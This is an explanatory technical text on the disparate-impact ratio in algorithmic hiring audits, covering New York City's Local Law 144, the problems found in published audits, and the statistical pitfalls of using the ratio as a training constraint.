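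The auditor can avoid it by comparing the groups within each job before combining the results. If job i has N applicants, of whom n_A and n_B belong to each group, and selects a people from A and b from B, the Mantel–Haenszel ratio is

R = Σ(b × n_A/N) / Σ(a × n_B/N)

where Σ means adding up over the jobs. It gives 1 in the first example and 0.5 in the second. It is still an average, so a job that favours A can cancel out one that favours B, and the report should list the separate counts as well. Nor does it settle who is responsible for the pattern of applications. If the employer steered B's applicants towards the more selective job, the combined ratio of 0.75 would reflect a real disadvantage that the adjusted ratio removes.

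### What New York City requires

Local Law 144 requires employers in New York City to have an independent auditor check automated hiring and promotion tools every year and to publish a summary. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law, and its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the calculations. If a tool selects people, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest selection rate of any group to get that group's impact ratio. The auditor does this separately for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. With two groups, the lower impact ratio is D.

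If a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with a scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample. This makes the ratio steadier, because about half of all applicants count as successes. But a selective employer's cutoff is above the median, and the ratio can be different there. In the worked audit, it is 0.95 at the median and 0.75 at the threshold of 80.

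Tied scores can also make the ratio of scoring rates undefined. If a tool rates applicants from one to five and gives 60% of them a five, the median is five and nobody scores above it. Every group's scoring rate is then zero, so every ratio is 0/0.

The law doesn't set a minimum ratio, and the rule doesn't require an interval. Employers must publish the number of applicants, the rates and the ratios for each group, but they don't have to publish the number selected. This matters little when rates are high, but a reader can't recover the counts from rounded rates of 1% or 2%.

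Auditors may leave out the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as they justify doing so and still publish the group's size and rate. This rule addresses small numbers only indirectly, because the ratio's reliability depends on the number of selections, not the group's share of the applicants. Group B in the worked audit has only 12 selections, but the exception doesn't cover it because it has 40% of the applicants. In a pool of a million, an auditor could leave out a group with 15,000 applicants and 300 selections, even though 300 selections are more than enough for a fairly precise ratio.

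In one of DCWP's examples, a tool selects seven of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, for a ratio of 0.789. One more selection would raise the ratio to 0.90. The auditor could omit this group because it is only 0.7% of the sample. In another example, with 168 applicants, two groups have only four members each. The auditor couldn't omit either group on the basis of size, because each is 2.4% of the sample, even though one person's score can change the group's ratio by a third.

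The rule also allows auditors to combine data from several employers that use the same tool, and to use test data if there is too little real data for a "statistically significant bias audit". The rule's definitions don't explain that phrase. Significance is normally a property of a difference, so, read literally, only an audit that found a disparity would qualify. A minimum number of selections per group would have been clearer.

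### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits from 44 reports that employers and vendors had published by early November 2024. At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. The researchers often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that had posted the report, and several employers' reports contained identical results. Some reports gave results for the same tool and data at more than one threshold. In one audit that used test data, the applicants' scores came from a random number function, so the ratios weren't evidence about the tool.

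In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which should be impossible because the rule compares each group with the one that has the highest rate. In one case, the auditor had apparently chosen the comparison group only from groups with more than 2% of the data, and a smaller group had a higher rate. In most of the others, the auditor had combined the data in a way that sometimes produced a comparison group that didn't have the highest rate.

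The most common problem was that the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, which happened in 83% of the audits. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far each ratio could move if all the unknown applicants belonged to one group. For a group with n applicants, s selections and x unknown applicants, the selection rate must be between s/(n + x) and (s + x)/(n + x). On this assumption, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. If the unknown applicants instead had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

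These limits are wider than necessary because the employer knows which applicants of unknown group the tool selected. Suppose the worked audit also had 50 applicants of unknown group. If A's rate stays at 2%, the general formula puts R between 0.71 and 3.65. If the auditor knows that the classifier selected only one of the 50, the range shrinks to between 0.71 and 0.81, though that person's group could still change the result from a fail to a pass.

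### The critique of the median

Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that no single threshold can show whether a scoring tool is fair. They work for Holistic AI, a firm that conducts these audits. One of their examples is the case of equal means and unequal spreads described earlier, where the ratio is 1 at the median but can fall far below 0.8 at stricter thresholds. In another, the two groups' scores match in the lower half, and the disparity appears only among high scorers.

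They also examined a recruitment company's scores from ten models for 77,460 candidates. The company selected candidates who scored at least 50 out of 100, a threshold that should usually be close to the median. For each model, they compared the two thresholds once by sex and once by ethnicity. In four of these 20 comparisons, at least one group passed at one threshold and failed at the other.

| Model | Group | Ratio at the median | Ratio at a score of 50 |
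|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black | 0.800 | 0.786 |
| 2 | Asian | 0.799 | 0.912 |
| 3 | Two or more ethnicities | 0.852 | 0.746 |
| 5 | Two or more ethnicities | 0.879 | 0.775 |

The choice of model mattered even more. Black candidates had the highest selection rate of any group under model 2, but under model 3 their ratio was 0.72 at the median and 0.70 at a score of 50. The models may have differed in design, so this doesn't measure the effect of retraining alone. Selection was also common here, and the same differences in scores would usually move the ratio further at lower selection rates.

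Filippi and colleagues propose two summaries of the whole curve: the average ratio over all possible selection rates, and the share of selection rates at which the ratio is at least 0.8. They weight every selection rate equally, which suits an employer who might select anywhere from the top 1% to the top 99% but hides problems at the top of the ranking. Selection rates below 2% get only a fiftieth of the weight, so a tool could fail at all of them and still score 0.98 or more on either measure. The formulas allow other weights, and an auditor of a selective employer should put most of the weight on the rates the employer might use. If the threshold is already known, Filippi and colleagues recommend using it directly.

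### Enforcement

Until recently, employers had little reason to worry about the quality of their audits. The New York State Comptroller reviewed DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, where the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems. The staff also made test calls to the city's complaint line, and 75% of them never reached DCWP.

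Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 17 potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the public posting of results. DCWP accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full, including stronger reviews of the audits. It declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody has complained about.

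Enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner who has made algorithmic decisions an early priority and has a larger budget, more staff and a new data division. But the law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can meet the audit requirement with a D of 0.3, or with a passing ratio that depends on a single person. The ratio may still matter under anti-discrimination law.

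### When the data cannot decide

An auditor can add a third verdict, inconclusive, to pass and fail. The classifier fails if the whole interval for R is below 0.8 or above 1.25, and passes if the whole interval is between those values. Otherwise the result is inconclusive. The worked audit is inconclusive because its interval, 0.38 to 1.49, extends past both limits.

Neither the audit's failing ratio nor its wide interval proves whether the true selection rates differ, although employers may be tempted to treat "not statistically significant" as a clean result. Given 36 selections in all, 12 selections from B are only about 1.3 times as likely if the true rates are equal as if B's true rate is half of A's, so the audit hardly distinguishes between the two cases.

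An employer who mistakes the failure for proof of unfairness may replace a fair classifier, or select one more person from B just to reach 0.81. If the employer instead mistakes the wide interval for proof of fairness, an unfair classifier may stay in use. This second mistake also gives employers a reason to collect less data, since that is the easiest way to get a wide interval.

The auditor could have foreseen the result. With 24 selections from A, the classifier would have clearly failed only if it had selected four or fewer people from B, or 34 or more. It could not have clearly passed, because the uncertainty in A's rate alone makes the interval too wide. Auditors should do this calculation before they start and tell the employer if a clear pass is impossible.

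If the report reaches no conclusion, the auditor should state what would settle the question, such as a number of further selections or a date for the next audit. In the meantime, the auditor can examine individual decisions, which doesn't require many selections. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, replaces the information that reveals an applicant's group with a favoured group's values, scores the applicant again and flags any decision that changes. In a test on census data, using this method to review 5% of decisions found 55% of the people whom the model had wrongly disadvantaged by this definition, compared with 6% when reviewers chose cases by group. The method can miss information that reveals group membership indirectly. But if it flagged a rejected applicant from B with a score of 79, the auditor would have evidence of unfair treatment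 that doesn't depend on whether D is 0.75 or 0.81.

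## What goes wrong when the ratio is used as a training constraint?

An auditor calculates the disparate-impact ratio D for a finished model, but a developer can also try to build a high ratio into the model during training. Training changes a model's parameters step by step to reduce its loss, a number that measures how badly its predictions fit the data. A developer can add a penalty for a low ratio and minimise

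loss + w × (1 − D)

where the weight w determines how much the ratio counts. The alternative is a constraint: the developer minimises the loss alone, but accepts only models with a D of at least 0.8.

Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, recommend constraints over penalties. A limit of 0.8 means the same thing whatever other requirements the model has to meet, whereas the right weight for a penalty depends on the data and on any other penalties. Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025), in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, found that increasing the penalty on the gap between two groups' selection rates did not always shrink the gap. With either method, the training algorithm must estimate the ratio and calculate how to improve it thousands of times, and both steps are harder when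 selection rates are low.

### The slope of the penalty

Most training methods follow the gradient, which is the set of slopes of the loss with respect to each parameter. For the penalty 1 − D, the slopes are those derived earlier for D with the signs reversed: −1/q for the lower selection rate and p/q² for the higher one. Training to reduce the penalty therefore raises the lower rate and reduces the higher one. The slopes are −2 and 1.8 when the rates are 45% and 50%, but −50 and 45 when they are 1.8% and 2%. A penalty weight that works well for a classifier with the first pair of rates could make the penalty dominate the training of a classifier with the second pair.

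The difference is smaller than these slopes suggest, because training changes selection rates only by changing scores, and the effect of a score change depends on the hazard rate. For normal scores, the hazard rate is only 3.3 times as high at a selection rate of 1% as at 50%. But this comparison applies to the exact gradient for a whole population, and training usually has only a rough estimate of that gradient.

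The disparate-impact ratio, D, peaks sharply where the two groups' selection rates are equal, so the slope of D with respect to a group's rate changes sign when that group overtakes the other. If both rates are about 2%, the slope jumps from +50 to −50. Suppose a developer could adjust the rates directly, changing each by 0.00001 times its slope at every step. If the rates start at 1.9% and 2%, each step changes the gap by about 0.1 percentage points, so the rates soon cross. D then keeps swinging between about 0.95 and 1 as the groups take turns having the lower rate. With rates near 50%, the same rule would keep D within 0.0001 of 1.

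Smaller steps reduce the swings but slow training. Requiring only that D be at least 0.8 usually avoids the swings, because the constraint has no effect once D is above 0.8. Another option is to penalise (ln R)², whose slope with respect to group A's rate, a, is 2 ln R/a when A is the named group. This slope shrinks smoothly to zero at parity, but away from parity it still grows as the rates fall.

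### Batches with nobody selected

Developers usually train neural networks on small batches of data, estimating the gradient from one batch at a time. Suppose a batch contains 32 people from each group, and the true selection rate is 1% in both groups. Each group has no selections in 72% of batches. In 53% of batches, the classifier selects no one from either group, so D is 0/0. In another 40%, it selects people from only one group, so D is 0. Only 8% of batches have selections from both groups, usually one from each.

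The true D is 1, but the average D computed from these batches is 0.59 if the software treats 0/0 as 1, and 0.07 if it treats 0/0 as 0. As with small audits, averaging over more batches doesn't correct this. At a selection rate of 50%, a group of 32 almost never has zero selections.

Larger batches help, but they have to be much larger. At a selection rate of 1%, a group needs about 300 people in the batch to have a 95% chance of at least one selection. Measuring the ratio accurately takes far more people. As calculated earlier, two groups with equal true rates of 1% need 15,300 people each to reduce the chance of D falling below 0.8 to 5%.

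### Training on scores instead of decisions

Even when each batch includes the whole data set, a tiny change in the parameters usually moves nobody across the threshold, so the selection rates stay the same until someone crosses it, then jump. In *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025) note that this makes gradient methods unsuitable for constraints on the rates themselves. Their benchmark instead constrains the gap between the groups' average losses, which changes smoothly but doesn't determine whom the model selects. Even for smoother constraints like these, they know of no algorithm guaranteed to work for neural networks in general.

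An early solution came from Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*. They replaced the ratio with the covariance between group membership and a person's signed distance from the decision boundary, and required it to stay between −c and c. For two groups, this covariance is

s(1 − s) × (difference between the groups' average distances)

where s is one group's share of the data. For models such as logistic regression, the constraint is convex, which means that standard methods can reliably find the best solution. The finished model also doesn't need to know anyone's group.

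But the covariance depends on averages, while only the highest scorers are selected at low rates. In the earlier example of two groups with equal means and standard deviations of 0.9 and 1, the covariance is zero at every threshold, but D falls from 1 at a selection rate of 50% to 0.49 at 1%. Even at ordinary rates, Khatti and colleagues found it hard to tell which limit on the covariance would produce a given ratio. *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (2020) found that existing substitutes of this kind did not closely follow the true difference in selection rates for a family of simple classifiers.

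Many developers now use a soft selection rate instead. They apply a smooth function, such as the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−t)), to each person's signed distance t from the threshold, which gives a value between 0 and 1, and average these values over the group. The value is 0.5 at the threshold, so the trained classifier selects everyone whose value is at least 0.5.

The soft ratio can satisfy the constraint when the actual decisions violate it. Suppose 20 of 1,000 people in group A have a soft value of 0.9, and the other 980 have 0.05. In group B, five of 1,000 have 0.9 and 995 have 0.05. The soft rates are 6.7% and 5.4%, for a ratio of 0.81, but the classifier selects 20 people from A and five from B, for a D of 0.25. Most of each soft rate comes from people the classifier rejects, who have the same soft value in both groups. If the classifier selected 500 people from A and 125 from B, and the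 soft values for selected and rejected people stayed the same, the soft ratio would be 0.33, much closer to the true 0.25.

Khatti and colleagues tested this on census data and law student records. When they applied the ratio constraint to an ordinary sigmoid, the soft ratio met the target but the actual ratio fell well short of it. With a different smooth function, closer to a step, the actual ratio came near the target. When they multiplied t by 50 to make the curves steeper, the actual ratio was close to the target with both functions.

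They also bound the *difference* between selection rates. If every soft value is within γ of 0 or 1, and the soft rates differ by at most ε, the actual rates differ by at most (ε + γ)/(1 − γ), which is about ε + γ when γ is small. This bound barely constrains the ratio when selection is rare. Even if the soft rates are equal and γ is only 0.01, the actual rates could be 1% and 2%, a ratio of 0.5.

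Steeper curves also have a drawback, because only people very close to the threshold affect the gradient. With t multiplied by 50, the slope for someone 0.2 from the threshold is about 5,000 times smaller than for someone exactly on it. Khatti and colleagues had no trouble training with steep curves, but the favourable outcome is common in both of their data sets, and their main experiments used all the training data at every step. At a 1% selection rate, a small batch might include nobody near the threshold.

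Cotter and colleagues combine the two approaches by using a soft version of the constraint to calculate the gradient and the actual decisions to determine how strongly training enforces the constraint. Their theoretical guarantee applies to a random mixture of models, with at most one more model than there are constraints. An applicant's result can therefore depend on which model the system draws. A developer can keep a single model instead, but the guarantee doesn't cover it.

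### Removing the division

The requirement that R be at least 0.8 can also be written without a ratio. With B as the named group and A as the comparison group, it becomes

rate B − 0.8 × rate A ≥ 0

To require a D of at least 0.8, the developer adds the same constraint with the groups swapped. Khatti and colleagues use this pair of constraints. *Classification with Fairness Constraints* (2018) similarly replaces ratio constraints, which are generally not convex, with linear limits on each group's rate.

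The slopes are now 1 and −0.8, however low the rates are, and there is no division by zero. Averaging over batches also gives the correct value, as long as every batch has the same number of people from each group. Values from individual batches are still noisy. If both true rates are 1%, the left-hand side should be 0.2 percentage points, but its standard deviation across batches of 32 people per group is about 2.3 points.

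The main drawback is the tolerance. Training software often accepts a small violation of a constraint, either because the user allows it or because the calculation stops before reaching an exact solution. If it accepts a violation of 0.01, the constraint becomes

R ≥ 0.8 − 0.01/(rate A)

| Rate of group A | Lowest rate allowed for group B | Lowest R allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 39% | 0.78 |
| 10% | 7% | 0.70 |
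| 2% | 0.6% | 0.30 |
| 1% | 0% | 0 |

At a rate of 1%, the constraint allows the classifier to exclude group B completely. Cotter and colleagues describe the same problem for precision, which is also a ratio. Violations of the same size in the linear version can correspond to different losses of precision.

Fairlearn uses linear constraints of this kind, but it compares each group's rate with the overall rate instead of with the other group's. Setting the bound to 0.8 therefore doesn't enforce the four-fifths rule. For two groups of equal size, rates of 40% and 60% would pass because 40% is four-fifths of the overall 50%, even though D is only 0.67. Guaranteeing a D of at least 0.8 for two such groups would require a bound of about 0.89.

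Fairlearn's *Mitigation* gives an example with a bound of 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.01. For two equally large groups with an overall rate of 50%, those settings allow rates of 44% and 56%, or a D of 0.79. With an overall rate of 2%, they allow 0.8% and 3.2%, or a D of 0.25. The tolerance is zero by default. But if the user sets no bound, Fairlearn allows each group's rate to differ from the overall rate by one percentage point, so with an overall rate of 1%, one group's rate could be 0% and the other's 2%.

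A smaller tolerance would limit how far R can fall, but it can make the calculation harder. Keeping R at 0.78 or above when group A's rate is 2% would require a tolerance of 0.0004 or less. Barthakur and Chamon (2025), in *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints*, warn that approximating an exact requirement by a very narrow range can make the problem numerically unstable, even if it is convex.

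### Models that select nobody, or the wrong people

If 1% of people are qualified, a classifier that rejects everyone is right 99% of the time. Its D is 0/0, which satisfies any ratio constraint if the software treats 0/0 as parity. The linear version of the constraint allows this classifier without a rule for 0/0, because 0 − 0.8 × 0 is 0. Selecting everyone also gives a D of 1 but is right only 1% of the time, so training is much more likely to end up near the classifier that selects nobody.

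One of Khatti and colleagues' models may have met its fairness constraints by predicting a low income for almost everyone, even though selection wasn't rare. On the Adult census data, the model was 81.4% accurate with the ratio constraint alone and 75.7% accurate with a second fairness constraint added. About 24% of people in that data set have high incomes, so predicting a low income for everyone would be about 76% accurate. With both constraints, the model was right for 69.3% of men and 88.8% of women, almost exactly the share of each group with low incomes. It satisfied the constraints almost perfectly but was probably nearly useless for finding high earners.

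A classifier can also meet the constraint by choosing badly from one group. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics* repeats an example from a textbook, in which a company hires from groups A and B at the same rate but chooses carefully in A and carelessly in B. B's recruits perform worse, which creates a bad track record for the group.

When selection rates are low, a classifier can raise D by selecting unqualified people from group B with little loss of accuracy. Suppose it selects ten of 1,000 people from A and four of 1,000 from B. Adding any four people from B raises D from 0.4 to 0.8, and even if all four are unqualified, overall accuracy falls by only 0.2 percentage points. If the classifier had selected 500 and 200, the same increase in D would require 200 more people from B, and choosing only unqualified ones would reduce accuracy by ten points. At low rates, then, the training loss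 does little to favor qualified people over unqualified ones in group B. A developer should check precision separately for each group.

### Remedies and what they cost

A floor on each group's selection rate, which Cotter and colleagues call minimum coverage, prevents the classifier from selecting nobody. It also limits the slopes, since 1/q cannot exceed one over the floor. But if the floor is higher than the share of people who are qualified, the classifier has to select unqualified people. If the floor is 5% and 1% of people are qualified, at least four-fifths of those selected are unqualified.

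A developer can go further and fix each group's selection rate. Barthakur and Chamon show how to train models with such exact requirements. If both rates are fixed at 2%, D is 1 and the classifier can't drift towards selecting no one. But the flip margin at parity is a ninth of the rate, so each rate still has to be accurate to within 0.22 percentage points to guarantee that D is at least 0.8.

Stratified batches contain a fixed number of people from each group. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) adds a final layer to a neural network that enforces a fairness limit within each batch, and examines when this also makes the combined results fair. Because the groups' proportions matter, the method keeps them constant across batches where it can. But stratifying a batch does not guarantee that the classifier selects anyone from either group. More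 than half of the earlier batches of 64 had no selections, even though they were stratified.

When batches are too small to stratify, the same paper enforces fairness over all the batches processed so far. This suits a system that receives a few applications at a time, but it means an applicant's result can depend on who applied earlier.

Developers can do something similar during training by keeping a running average of each group's selection rate. After every batch, the new average might be 99% of the old one plus 1% of the latest rate. This is about as reliable as averaging 200 batches equally, where we would expect about 64 selections per group in the example above. Even if the groups' true selection rates were equal, the estimated D would be below 0.8 about 21% of the time. A longer average would be steadier, but it would include more results from earlier versions of the model, so the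 constraint could push the model in a direction that is no longer right.

Smoothing adds a constant c to both rates, which changes the ratio to (p + c)/(q + c) and limits its slopes to at most 1/c. But if c is 1%, rates of 0% and 0.2% give a smoothed ratio of 0.83, so a classifier can exclude one group completely and still pass. A classifier that selects nobody gets a ratio of 1. Smoothing therefore makes training steadier by weakening the requirement most when selection rates are lowest.

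Another option is to aim higher than 0.8. If a classifier's true rates are 2% and 1.6%, about half of future samples will have a D below 0.8, even with 10,000 people per group. With true rates of 2% and 1.8%, or a D of 0.9, only about 12% of samples that size will. The higher target can reduce accuracy, and it protects only against chance variation, not against differences between later applicants and the people in the training data.

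With high-confidence constraints, the safety margin depends on the amount of data. Seldonian algorithms, which Yeh and colleagues used to compare ratio and difference constraints, test a candidate model on separate data and return it only if the test shows with high confidence that the model meets the limit. When selection is rare, they may often return no model. If the observed D is 0.9, showing with 95% confidence that the true ratio is above 0.8 takes about 430 people per group when the higher selection rate is 50%, and about 20,000 when it is 2%.

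Developers can also train the classifier without the constraint and set the thresholds afterwards. Setting thresholds doesn't require gradients or soft scores, because developers can count actual decisions on separate data. But equalising the selection rates usually requires a different threshold for each group. Zafar and colleagues designed their method to avoid using group membership in decisions, since that can itself be unlawful discrimination. Title VII explicitly forbids different cutoff scores by race or sex on employment-related tests.

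Equalizing rates can also make a model flag too many people. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, a lending model initially flagged borrowers in the lowest income quartile as likely defaulters 2.8 times as often as those in the highest. Adjusting the thresholds brought that ratio to 0.97, but only by raising the share of borrowers flagged to about 40%, as mentioned earlier, which is twice the share who actually default. A limit on the overall flagging rate would have prevented this. The adjustments also produced a ratio of 1.03 for Pacific Islanders in another data set, which looks excellent, but that group had only 33 members.

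Developers can retrain a model with different random choices and compare the results, without using a constraint or separate thresholds. Under the rule in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, they stop retraining when an upper estimate of the benefit from one more model falls below a level they have chosen. If few people are selected, developers need a large, separate test set to compare the models, because otherwise the model with the best ratio may have come out ahead by chance.

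### When some group labels are wrong

All these methods assume that the training data record each person's group correctly. But people may misreport their group, or a company may guess it from names and addresses. *Fair Classification with Adversarial Perturbations* (Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi, 2021) considers the worst case, where an adversary sees all the training data, chooses a share η of the people and changes their group labels.

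When few people are selected, the adversary can change D substantially by relabeling only a few of them. Suppose a classifier selects 50 people from each of two groups of 5,000. If the adversary relabels 20 of the people selected from group B as members of group A, D appears to fall from 1 to 0.43, although only 0.2% of the labels have changed. If the classifier had selected 2,500 from each group, the same 20 changes would have lowered D only to 0.99. The adversary could also make an unequal classifier look fair, so that it satisfies the training constraint.

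Celis and colleagues prevent this by requiring a minimum number of selections. As in *Fair Classification with Noisy Protected Attributes*, they assume that under the best fair classifier, a random person has at least a λ chance of both belonging to a given group and being selected. The adversary can change this chance by at most η, a proportional change of at most η/λ, so a large λ keeps the ratio stable.

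Their method then minimises errors on the altered data under two constraints. Leaving out a small allowance for sampling error, and with a target of 0.8, these are

D ≥ 0.8 × [(1 − η/λ)/(1 + η/λ)]²

share of people who belong to the group and are selected ≥ λ − η, for each group

The first constraint is looser than 0.8 so that wrong labels don't rule out the best fair classifier. The second rules out classifiers with so few selections that the adversary could distort their ratios.

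With enough data, the resulting classifier's error rate is at most about 2η above that of the best fair classifier, and its true D falls short of 0.8 by at most about 6.4η/(λ − 2η). Suppose 0.1% of the labels are wrong and the two groups are equally large. If the best fair classifier selects half of each group, λ is 0.25 and the true D is at least about 0.77. If it selects 1% of each group, λ is 0.005. The first constraint then requires a D of only 0.36 on the altered data, and the limit on the shortfall is above 2, so it guarantees nothing about the true D. Getting the same guarantee as at 50% would require that no more than one label in 50,000 be wrong.

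A better algorithm could not avoid the problem entirely. Celis and colleagues prove that if λ can be arbitrarily close to zero, no method can guarantee both a reasonable error rate and a D within 0.3 of the 0.8 target, however few labels the adversary changes. This holds for all but very simple types of model. To prove it, they construct populations that need different classifiers but that the adversary can make look the same in the training data. They also show that, for a given λ, no method can improve on their fairness guarantee by more than a constant factor without becoming much less accurate.

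In practice, nobody knows λ exactly, so the developer has to estimate it before training. If the estimate is too high, the second constraint can exclude the best fair classifier. If it is too low, the first constraint becomes so loose that it hardly restricts the ratio.
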